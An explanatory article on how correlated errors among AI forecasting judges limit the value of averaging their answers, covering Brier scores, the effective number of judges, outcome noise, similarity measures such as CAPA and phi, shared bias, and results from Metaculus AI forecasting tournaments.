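# Measuring correlation among AI judges in slowly resolving forecasting and policy questions

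## Forecasts, scores and why shared errors matter

Suppose a trade ministry asks five AI systems whether a proposed trade policy will raise manufacturing employment within six years, and each gives a probability of about 80%. An official who reads all five answers will probably feel surer than one who reads a single answer. The fifth answer adds a good deal to the first if the systems reached 80% independently, with separate mistakes, but it adds little if they all learned from the same economics papers, ran much the same searches and misjudged the pace of factory automation in the same way.

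An AI judge is an AI system, together with its prompt and search tools, that gives a probability or a verdict on a question. A panel is a set of AI judges whose answers to the same questions are combined, most simply by averaging. The error correlation of two judges is the correlation between their errors across many questions. The higher it is among the judges on a panel, the less the panel gains from adding more judges.

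### Questions and scores

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is settled under rules, written in advance, for what counts as a yes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested combinations of AI forecasters on 113 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. One asked whether the chat company Discord would announce before July 1, 2025 that it planned to sell shares to the public. Discord made no such announcement in time, so the question resolved no.

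The ministry's question is not yet in that form because "raise" could mean above today's level or above the level employment would have reached without the policy, and a statistical office publishes only actual employment figures. For now, we take it to mean that the official count of manufacturing jobs in six years will be higher than today's. The horizon, the time between a forecast and the date by which its question must resolve, is then six years. The Metaculus questions, by contrast, all resolved between May and July 2025.

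Forecasters score a forecast by its distance from the outcome, because a forecast of 80% is seldom simply right or wrong. The outcome is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the Brier score is the square of that error. If a judge gives employment an 80% chance of rising and it rises, the signed error is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the Brier score is 0.04. If employment does not rise, the signed error is +0.8 and the Brier score is 0.64. Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

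Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the chance of a yes is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.17. Aitchison and colleagues use a logarithmic score with the same property. Squared error is more convenient here because the algebra of averages is exact for it.

### When two judges err together

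The table below is an illustration with invented forecasts from two judges on four questions.

| Question | Outcome | Judge A's forecast | A's signed error | Judge B's forecast | B's signed error | Product of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| 2 | no | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | no | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.03 |

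Each judge's errors happen to average zero, so the variance of a judge's errors is the mean of their squares, which is 0.095 for A and 0.075 for B. The covariance is the mean of the products in the last column, 0.0725. When errors do not average zero, one first subtracts each judge's mean error. A positive covariance means that the judges tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Its size depends on how large the errors are, so statisticians divide it by the square root of the product of the two variances. The result is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.86 here.

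Averaging the two forecasts gives a mean Brier score of 0.079, compared with an average of 0.085 for the two judges individually. If their errors had zero covariance, the score would have been 0.0425, half that of a typical member, so the covariance removed most of the benefit that averaging could have brought.

Both judges err in the same direction on every row of the table. This always happens on yes-or-no questions, because the outcome is scored as 1 or 0 and a probability must lie between those values. Some of the correlation in the table is therefore outcome noise, the part of the signed error that would remain even with the best forecast from the available information.

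### The effective number of judges

Take k judges whose errors all have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the k errors divided by k. The variance of that sum contains k variances, each equal to σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

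An average of n independent judges of the same quality would have error variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges, that is, how many independent judges would reduce error as much as the correlated panel does:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table gives the results for the ministry's panel at three assumed correlations. The middle columns show how much of a single judge's error variance remains after averaging.

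| Assumed ρ | Variance left with four judges | Variance left with five judges | Effective number of five judges | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 60% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 84% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the fifth answer removes 1% of the original variance. The last column shows the limit as the panel grows. The variance approaches ρσ², so the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent judges.

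The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations. When the variances differ, a plain average can be less accurate than the better judge alone. For example, if two judges have uncorrelated errors with variances of 0.04 and 0.16, their average has an error variance of 0.05.

Equal correlations matter less than one might think. When the variances are equal, the variance of a plain average depends only on the mean of the pairwise correlations, so the formula stays exact with that mean in place of ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checks it against an alternative that does not assume equal correlations:

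n = k / λmax

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the k-by-k table of pairwise correlations with ones on its diagonal. It measures how much of the judges' total variation lies along their strongest shared pattern. It ranges from 1 for uncorrelated judges, which gives an effective number of k, to k for judges with identical errors, which gives an effective number of 1. When all correlations are equal and positive, λmax equals 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the two formulas agree.

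The two versions of the effective number diverge when a panel contains a clique. Suppose three of five equally accurate judges run on the same base model and have error correlations of 0.8 with each other, while the other two judges' errors are uncorrelated with anyone else's. The mean correlation is 0.24, which gives an effective number of 2.55. The largest eigenvalue is 2.6, which gives 1.92. The correct figure for the plain average is 2.55. The eigenvalue version can never exceed the mean-correlation version, so it is a cautious figure that reacts to cliques. In Kohli's panel of nine language models, which classified short texts with known answers, the mean-correlation version was 2.18 and the eigenvalue version was 2.16.

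Both formulas miss two problems, constant bias and noise. If every judge is ten points too high on every question, subtracting the mean error hides the bias, and averaging the judges does not remove it. Noise can lower ρ without improving the panel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split each answer's error into a part common to all of a model's answers on an item and a part specific to one answer, and they do not treat a low ρ by itself as evidence of diversity. In a made-up example, five judges share an error component with variance 0.04, and each adds a private component with variance 0.01. Then ρ is 0.8, the effective number is 1.19, and the average has error variance 0.042. If the private variance rises to 0.04, ρ falls to 0.5 and the effective number rises to 1.67, but the average gets worse, with error variance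 0.048. The effective number rises because it compares the panel's error with that of its own members, which has grown by more.

### Why disagreement does not prove independence

It would be convenient to read the correlation off the answers themselves, since these are available today. There is an exact relation that seems to invite this. Aitchison and colleagues credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks. For any single question,

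squared error of the average forecast = mean squared error of the members − spread

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the members' forecasts from their average. In the table of two judges, the members' mean squared error is 0.085 and the mean spread is 0.00625, which leaves the 0.079 found above. So an average can never score worse than its typical member, and it beats that member by exactly the amount of disagreement.

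The spread of a panel's forecasts does not depend on the outcome. If the ministry's five judges forecast 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%, the spread is 0.005 whether or not employment rises, but their mean squared error is 0.045 if it rises and 0.645 if it does not. Averaging the forecasts reduces the squared error by 0.005 in both cases, which in the second case still leaves a very large error that all five judges share.

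The spread of the forecasts does not reveal ρ either, because an error common to all the judges moves every forecast by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Under the equal-variance, equal-correlation assumptions, and with judges free of constant bias, the expected spread is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, so a known spread determines only the product σ²(1 − ρ). If that product is 0.01, the judges may have a variance of 0.01 and no correlation, or a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8. Five judges in the first case are equivalent to five independent judges with the same variance, and five in the second case to only 1.19, but both panels have the same expected spread, so it cannot distinguish them when they answer.

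A small spread is just as hard to interpret, because judges can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of language models estimate unknown quantities, then revise their answers over several rounds after seeing one another's. The debate cut disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error essentially unchanged.

Disagreement can still be useful. Among judges of similar accuracy, the identity implies that a panel with more spread will have a more accurate average forecast. In an example from Aitchison and colleagues, the model Grok 4 ranked third of five on its own, yet leaving it out hurt their best five-forecast combination more than leaving out any other model. But they could tell that the models were similarly accurate because all 113 questions had resolved.

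### Where the formula comes from

Survey statisticians faced this problem before forecasters did. Interviewing ten households on one street provides less information about a country than interviewing ten scattered across it, because neighbours resemble one another. Such clustering multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. Kohli takes the effective number from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, as do Fortuna and Bertalanič.

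Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled the joint distribution of errors in estimates from experts and other sources, with special attention to the normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, described what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, noted that the equivalent number of independent sources sometimes has an exact value and sometimes only upper and lower bounds.

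Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model in which each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus some noise. Correlation between the experts rises when the cues themselves are correlated and when the experts weight them alike. The model extends naturally to AI judges that read the same web pages, but it describes correlation between opinions, whereas correlation between errors limits a panel. Two excellent forecasters will have highly correlated opinions simply because both track the truth.

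Errors are what Clemen and Winkler measured a year after their theoretical paper. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared four leading econometric models' forecasts of growth in United States gross national product (GNP), made one to four quarters ahead. All 48 pairwise error correlations lay between 0.82 and 0.96. Their figures allow a rough check of the formula. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead the six correlations average 0.86, so four models should be worth 1.12 independent ones, and averaging should cut the mean squared error by about 10.5%. It fell from 20.1 for the typical model to 18.2 for the average, or just under 10%. (The correlations and the squared errors may not cover exactly the same quarters.)

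The same paper shows that relying on correlations estimated from little data can produce very poor forecasts. Clemen and Winkler also computed the weights that would minimise error if the estimated variances and correlations were right. In one case, where the estimates used only the five preceding quarters, the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. The plain average, which is the right rule when forecasters have equal variances and equal correlations, did much better overall than these weights.

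Those economists had data from 45 or 46 past quarters and never waited more than about a year to see a forecast's error. The ministry's question has a six-year horizon. The ministry needs ρ now, to decide whether five answers of 80% deserve more trust than one, but nobody can calculate the errors that ρ describes until the employment figures come out.

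## What a shared error is when the outcome is yes or no

Suppose the six years pass and the official count shows fewer manufacturing jobs than before. All five judges said about 80%, so each has a signed error of about +0.8. They may all have made the same mistake, or the evidence available at the start may have supported 80%. In that second case, employment would still fail to rise one time in five, and a perfect forecaster would have had the same error of +0.8. The judges' errors are correlated in both cases, so a correlation computed from signed errors does not distinguish them.

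### Judgment error and outcome noise

Let π be the best probability that the available information supported, f a judge's forecast, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

f − y = (f − π) + (π − y)

Here f − π is the judgment error and π − y is the outcome noise. Every judge has the same outcome noise on a given question, because it doesn't depend on the forecast.

Now take two judges with judgment errors a and b, and write u for the noise they share. The product of their signed errors is

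(a + u)(b + u) = ab + au + bu + u²

To average this over many questions we need one assumption: given π, the outcome is independent of the judges' errors. In other words, someone who already knows π learns nothing more about the event from hearing that a judge was too high. The outcome is yes with probability π, so u then averages zero whatever a and b are, and the terms au and bu drop out. The last term does not. With probability π the outcome is yes and u² is (1 − π)², and with probability 1 − π it is no and u² is π². The average is π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π², which simplifies to π(1 − π). So

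expected product of signed errors = expected product of judgment errors + mean of π(1 − π)

The second term is the same for every pair of judges. It is 0.25 when π is 50%, 0.09 when π is 10% or 90%, and zero when the evidence settles the outcome. A ministry can't reduce it by recruiting more diverse judges, because it depends only on the event and the evidence.

If A and B are the same judge, the equation gives the expected Brier score as the mean squared judgment error plus the mean of π(1 − π). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this as a special case of a rule for all scores that reward honest forecasts. Machine-learning researchers often use other names for the two parts. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses "epistemic loss" for the first and "irreducible" or "aleatoric" loss for the second.

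Noise in the outcome can make two judges' signed errors strongly correlated even when their errors of judgment are independent. Suppose the mean of π(1 − π) is 0.15 and these independent errors of judgment have mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Each judge's signed error then has variance 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. The covariance between the two judges' signed errors is 0 + 0.15 = 0.15, so their correlation is 0.15/0.19, or about 0.79.

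If the judgment errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, the signed-error correlation would be 0.17/0.19, or 0.89, and if they were identical it would be 1. The signed-error correlation therefore ranges only from 0.79 to 1 as judgment errors go from independent to identical. In this example, if the measured correlation is off by 0.02, the correlation of judgment errors inferred from it is off by almost 0.1.

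Averaging can remove most of the avoidable error even when the effective number of judges is close to 1. With the same figures, five judges have an effective number of 1.2. Averaging their forecasts reduces the expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.158, and no forecaster with the same information could get below 0.15, so the panel removes four-fifths of the error that could be removed. Five judges with identical judgment errors would have an effective number of 1, and averaging their forecasts would remove none of that error.

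Nobody observes π, so the size of the noise has to be inferred. A forecaster who has only the available information can't achieve a long-run Brier score below the mean of π(1 − π), so the best long-run score that any such forecaster achieves is an upper limit on the noise.

### The best probability depends on what counts as available

Whether an error counts as judgment error or outcome noise depends on what "available" means. Suppose a large steelworks had published a closure notice before the judges made their forecasts, and all five failed to find it. If "available" means everything on the public record, π was below 80% and the judges shared a judgment error. If it means only the documents that the ministry gave the judges, the closure counts as outcome noise. A pandemic in the fourth year that nobody could have foreseen is outcome noise under either definition.

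As defined here, π is the probability that a given body of information supports, and it need not be a property of the world. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) calls the idea of a "true" probability controversial and instead treats a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself. In its framework, forecasters disagree because they use different information. One of its examples shows why the body of information behind π has to be specified.

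A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters must say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees a single flip come up heads, and each correctly answers 2/3. The best combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, and 4/5 if they saw different flips of the drawn coin. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so they alone can't show which combined answer is right.

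We can extend the example by averaging over all possible results of the flips (these figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper). Each forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.167 whether they see the same flip or different ones. When both see the same flip, all of this is outcome noise, and their signed errors have a correlation of 1. When they see different flips, and both flips count as available, only 0.1 is noise. The other 0.067 counts as judgment error because each forecaster lacked a fact that the other had, even though neither reasoned badly. The correlation is then 0.67 between their signed errors but only 0.17 between their judgment errors.

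Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the general version. As the available information grows, the noise shrinks by exactly the amount that the judgment error increases, so the noise is irreducible only relative to what one can observe. They also show that a well-calibrated judge can still make judgment errors. A judge is calibrated if, among the questions to which it gives 70%, about 70% come out yes, and likewise for every other number. In their example, half the cases have a probability of 90% and half have 10%. A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a mean squared judgment error of 0.16. Two judges that both always answered 50% would make identical judgment errors on every question, and those errors would not show up in either one's calibration record.

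The derivation fails if a judge has information that π leaves out. Suppose π is 60% and one judge's training data included the answer. That judge's forecast will be above 60% when the answer is yes and below 60% when it is no, so its judgment error predicts the outcome and the terms au and bu no longer average zero. The remedy is to define the available information to include everything that any judge on the panel had.

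Much of the work on correlated AI errors uses questions whose answers already exist, such as exam questions. For these, π is 0 or 1, the noise is zero, and all error is judgment error. A correlation from such a benchmark is therefore not comparable with one from a forecasting tournament. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes close to directly testing how outcome noise affects the correlation. Its judges choose the better of two responses, and a reference label marks the right choice. Randomly flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels, a kind of artificial outcome noise, raised the mean correlation between judges' mistakes only from 0.208 to 0.226.

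That is reassuring for their ten judges, which were right only about 63% of the time and so made many mistakes of their own. It would not hold for more accurate judges. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and make their mistakes independently, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the correlation between their apparent mistakes is 0.46.

### Measures of dependence

Researchers measure the dependence between AI judges in at least eight ways, and several of these are called just "correlation" or "similarity".

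| Measure | What it compares | Needs outcomes? | Main weakness on yes-or-no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-error correlation | Forecast minus outcome | Yes | Outcome noise raises it |
| Squared-error correlation | Brier scores | Yes | A few large misses can dominate it |
| Phi coefficient | Right-or-wrong verdicts | Yes | Treats 51% and 99% alike |
| Latent correlation | Assumed scores behind the verdicts | Yes | Fails for judges that nearly always give the same verdict |
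| Agreement when both are wrong | The wrong answers chosen | Yes | Always 100% |
| Chance-adjusted similarity (CAPA) | Probabilities, adjusted for accuracy | Yes, for the adjustment | Counts hedging as disagreement |
| Correlation of log-odds forecasts | Forecasts only | No | High for any two skilled judges |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Forecasts only | No | Measures distance between forecasts, not error |

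**Signed and squared errors.** All judges err in the same direction on a yes-or-no question, so a mix of yes and no outcomes is enough to correlate their signed errors. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and the size of each judge's error is 0.2 or 0.4, chosen by a separate coin toss for each question. The signed-error correlation is 0.9, but the squared-error correlation is zero because the sizes of the judges' errors are independent. Squared errors therefore show whether two judges find the same questions hard, which signed errors show only weakly.

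A judge's yes-or-no verdict, or its forecast rounded to yes or no at 50%, can be coded as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The ordinary correlation between two judges' codes is the phi coefficient, which Hossain and colleagues estimate. Its possible range depends on how often each judge errs. If one judge is wrong 10% of the time and another 30%, phi can't exceed 0.51, even if the second judge is wrong every time the first is.

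Latent correlation is an attempt to get round this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model judges that approve or reject proposals. Behind each verdict they assume an unobserved score,

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where W is a random draw common to all judges, ε is a judge's private draw, and both follow the standard normal distribution. A judge approves when its score falls below a cutoff, and the cutoff determines how often it approves. The latent correlation is ρ. If it is 0.5, two judges that are each wrong half the time have a phi of 0.33, and two that are each wrong 10% of the time have a phi of 0.25, so phi falls although ρ has not changed.

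Li and Hai estimate ρ separately for good and bad proposals, since judges may share the errors that let bad proposals through but not the errors that block good ones. The forecasting equivalent would be to estimate ρ separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. This removes the effect of outcomes alternating between yes and no, but some noise remains because judges who follow the evidence will still be wrong together whenever something unlikely happens.

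**Agreement when both are wrong.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. With four options, models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time, and the paper compares the observed rate with that baseline. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the observed rate and the baseline are both 100% and the measure is useless. For ratings of job applicants, the paper instead subtracts a human's rating from each model's and correlates the differences, which is much closer to a signed-error correlation.

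**Chance-adjusted similarity.** Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they are independent, and CAPA is meant to count only the agreement beyond that. It has the form

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

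The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. On a yes-or-no question with forecasts f and g it is fg + (1 − f)(1 − g), averaged over questions. For the chance agreement, let p be the average probability that one model gave to the correct answer and q the other's average. Then it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). (With more than two options, the second product is multiplied by the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options.)

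Goel and colleagues give an example in which two models answer two questions. The first option is correct on the first question, and the second option is correct on the second. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Observed agreement is 0.61, chance agreement is about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21. If one rounds the probabilities to verdicts, the models agree on both questions, and CAPA reduces to an older measure called error consistency, which equals 1 here. They regard the lower figure as more accurate because the models differ in confidence.

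This property is a drawback for forecasts because 60% may be the best possible forecast of a future event, whereas on an exam question it signals uncertainty about a settled answer. If two identical judges answer 60% to every question and 60% of the outcomes are yes, their signed errors have a correlation of 1, but their CAPA is 0.04. On yes-or-no questions, the numerator of CAPA is twice the covariance of the two judges' absolute errors, while the denominator is as large as it would be if both judges only answered 0% or 100%. Cautious forecasts therefore keep CAPA low however closely the judges agree.

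**Measures that need no outcomes.** The log-odds of a forecast f are log(f/(1 − f)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. This scale properly separates 90% from 99%, placing them about as far apart as 50% and 90%. One can correlate two judges' log-odds on the day they answer, but this measures the correlation between their opinions. One can't get the correlation between their errors by subtracting the outcome from each forecast on this scale, because the log-odds of a certain event are infinite.

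*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports pairwise correlations of 0.378 to 0.700 between the forecasts of different AI frameworks. It attributes them to shared assets and market conditions as well as to possible shared model behaviour. This is a reason for caution about opinion correlations generally, since two judges that both correctly identify which assets are volatile will agree about them.

Aitchison and colleagues instead use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two forecasts. If a forecast is right, replacing it with the midpoint of the two lowers the expected logarithmic score, and the divergence is the average of this loss over both forecasts. It is zero when the forecasts are identical. Aitchison and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "highly correlated" they mean that the models' predicted probabilities are close. Goel and colleagues reject the divergence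 as a similarity measure because it does not adjust for accuracy.

### Four measures on the same eight questions

The forecasts below are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Judge A | Judge B | A's signed error | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
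| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 6 | no | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 8 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.60 |

The results could hardly be further apart:

- signed-error correlation: 0.91
- squared-error correlation: 0.46
- CAPA: 0.11
- phi coefficient: −0.33

These values are all calculated correctly. The signed errors change sign together as the outcomes alternate, and they are large on the same four questions. Squaring removes the signs, so the squared errors show only that questions 3, 4, 7 and 8 were hard for both judges. CAPA also reflects this shared difficulty, but less strongly, because the forecasts on those questions are close to 50%. Phi is negative because the judges fall on opposite sides of 50% on each hard question, so exactly one of them is wrong.

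The right figure depends on what the ministry does with the answers. If it averages the probabilities, it should use the signed-error correlation, which correctly predicts that averaging will cut the Brier score only from 0.1425 to 0.136. If it counts verdicts, it should use phi, and two judges that are never wrong together are valuable because a third judge can break the tie when they disagree.

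None of the four shows whether the judges make similar judgment errors, because forecasts and outcomes do not determine the correlation of those errors without some assumption about π. Suppose the available evidence settled all eight questions. Then every π is 0 or 1, the signed errors are judgment errors, and their correlation is 0.91. Now suppose instead that the best available probabilities were 85% on questions 1 and 2, 15% on questions 5 and 6, and 50% on the rest. Then wherever A is too high, B is too low by the same amount, so their judgment errors have a correlation of −1 and the average of their forecasts equals the best available probability on every question. The table is equally compatible with both assumptions.

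### Shared bias that a correlation leaves out

A correlation leaves out each judge's mean error, so it shows only whether two judges are worse than usual on the same questions. If a judge is too optimistic by the same amount on every question, the correlation doesn't reflect that bias, because the judge is never worse than usual.

As an extreme example, suppose two judges forecast whether each of four trade policies will raise employment, and all four questions resolve no. Judge A forecasts 60, 60, 80 and 80%, and judge B forecasts 60, 80, 60 and 80%. Both have a mean signed error of +0.7. Their errors vary around that mean by 0.1 in either direction and are uncorrelated, so their effective number is 2, ordinarily the maximum for two judges. But their average forecast is 60, 70, 70 and 80%, on the wrong side of 50% every time. Averaging halves the variance of the error from 0.01 to 0.005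 but leaves the squared bias at 0.49, so the Brier score only falls from 0.5 to 0.495. Phi would not reveal the shared error either, because it is undefined when neither judge is ever right.

Real models have milder biases of this kind. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies and found that all three leaned towards yes. Their mean signed errors were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini, so averaging the three models' forecasts still gives a result about 11 percentage points too high on average. The squared bias accounts for between 3% and 11% of each model's Brier score, but the error correlation of 0.77 that Spiro reports does not reflect it.

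Shared bias is in one respect the easier problem, since one can subtract 11 points from future forecasts if the bias is stable. But detecting it takes many questions, because outcome noise averages out to zero only in the long run. With a mean π(1 − π) of 0.15, noise alone gives the mean signed error a standard deviation of 0.14 over eight independent questions and 0.016 over 568. A ten-point bias would therefore be indistinguishable from noise over eight questions but obvious over 568.

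The average correlation can also be low even when some of the judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues examined cases in which a vulnerable subgroup of judges fails together while the others do not. In these cases, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as the panel's majority decisions become less reliable.

Whether a shared error appears as bias or as correlation depends partly on which questions are pooled. Suppose several judges are all ten points too high on trade questions and ten points too low on election questions. Over an equal mix, their mean judgment error is zero and the shared error appears as correlation. On trade questions alone, the error is pure bias and does not show up in the correlation. The ministry asks only about trade, so it needs each judge's mean signed error on trade questions as well as the correlation.

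## How tournaments between AI forecasters work

To estimate either figure, the ministry needs many questions that the same judges answered under known conditions and that have since resolved. Forecasting tournaments produce hundreds of such questions. Their organisers publish rankings because they mainly want to find out which AI system forecasts best, but the forecasts behind a ranking can also be used to estimate a correlation.

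### One question from writing to scoring

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI judges (which it calls bots) compete for prize money. The latest season with published results ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026. One of its questions asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1.

Each question comes with background, resolution criteria and fine print. In Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a new question opened every two hours, and bots had an hour and a half to research it and submit a forecast. The rules allow no human in the loop and require every bot to post its reasoning with its forecast. Metaculus also hid its professional forecasters' answers so that bots couldn't copy them.

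Bots can make correlated errors even when their forecasts are hidden from each other. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a survey of bot makers from the same season, listed checking similar questions and prediction markets as one strategy. Two bots that look up the same market price can share its error.

The Anthropic question resolved yes. Metaculus annulled 30 of the season's 327 questions, leaving 297. Just over half of the 327 were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options. Metaculus gave some questions special weights because their outcomes might be correlated. Questions whose outcomes depend on the same event or trend form a question cluster, and counting them as independent overstates how much data there is.

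Only the forecast that stands when a question closes earns a score. This peer score compares p, the probability that a bot gave to the actual outcome, with g, the geometric mean of the probabilities that its competitors gave to it:

peer score = 100 × ln(p / g)

Suppose judges A, B and C forecast 90%, 50% and 60% on a question that resolves yes. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so g for judge A is √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.548, and A scores about 50. The scores on a question always add up to zero. The table adds another question that resolves yes. All the forecasts are invented.

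| Judge | Forecasts on the two questions | Peer scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 50% | +49.7, −38.5 | +11.2 |
| B | 50%, 90% | −38.5, +49.7 | +11.2 |
| C | 60%, 60% | −11.2, −11.2 | −22.3 |

A and B tie because they are good at different questions. If B were replaced with an exact copy of A, the scores on each question would change, but A and B would still tie at +11.2 and C would still have −22.3, so the leaderboard would be identical. The pair would be less valuable, however, because averaging A with its copy leaves the mean Brier score at 0.13, while averaging the original A and B gives 70% on both questions and cuts the score to 0.09.

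Peer scores also leave out any error that all the judges share. If all three forecast 80% and the answer is no, each has a signed error of +0.8 and a peer score of zero. Correlations among the judges' errors therefore have to be calculated from the forecasts rather than the peer scores. Because peer scores add up to zero on each question, the correlations among three judges with equally variable scores must average −0.5, whatever their errors are.

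### The spring 2026 results

Outside makers entered 111 of the season's 173 bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points a question. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so their order is uncertain. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, which favours those that answer more questions. Metaculus's best bot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a short fixed prompt, came 18th.

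Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus formed a bot team by picking ten bots based on their results on the remaining questions and combining their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team trailed the Pro team by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points per question. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot.

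Unlike the bots, the Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. A correlation among the Pros would partly reflect their conversation, so it wouldn't be comparable with one among the bots.

Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team. The top bot alone trailed the Pros by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. This decline probably has more to do with skill than with correlated errors. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each added bot was weaker than the last, and correlated errors alone would make the gains level off but not reverse them.

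### Other live benchmarks

Three other benchmarks ask AI systems about events that have not happened yet.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Horizon | Search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | Metaculus question writers | Up to a few months | Each bot chooses its own | Probabilities |
| ForecastBench | Data series, prediction markets and forecasting platforms | A week to several years | None for the baseline models | Probability of yes |
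| Prophet Arena | Prediction markets | Until the market closes | Organisers give every model the same news and prices | Probabilities |
| FutureX | A wide range of websites | About a week | Agents search the live web | A single answer |

According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), ForecastBench draws half of its questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. This method easily produces many questions, but questions based on related series are likely to form clusters.

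The search conditions matter more for a study of correlation than for a ranking. When every model in Prophet Arena reads the same file, an omission from that file can mislead them all. ForecastBench's baseline models receive no news, so any correlation among their forecasts must come from their training, their prompts and the questions. FutureX's single answers are either right or wrong, so they can be used to calculate a phi coefficient or a latent correlation, but not signed errors.

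### Paired comparisons

Correlation also affects how precisely one can rank the judges. ForecastBench's developers point out that models tend to be accurate on the same questions, so a comparison of two models question by question is more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. If the scores of two models have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, then

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

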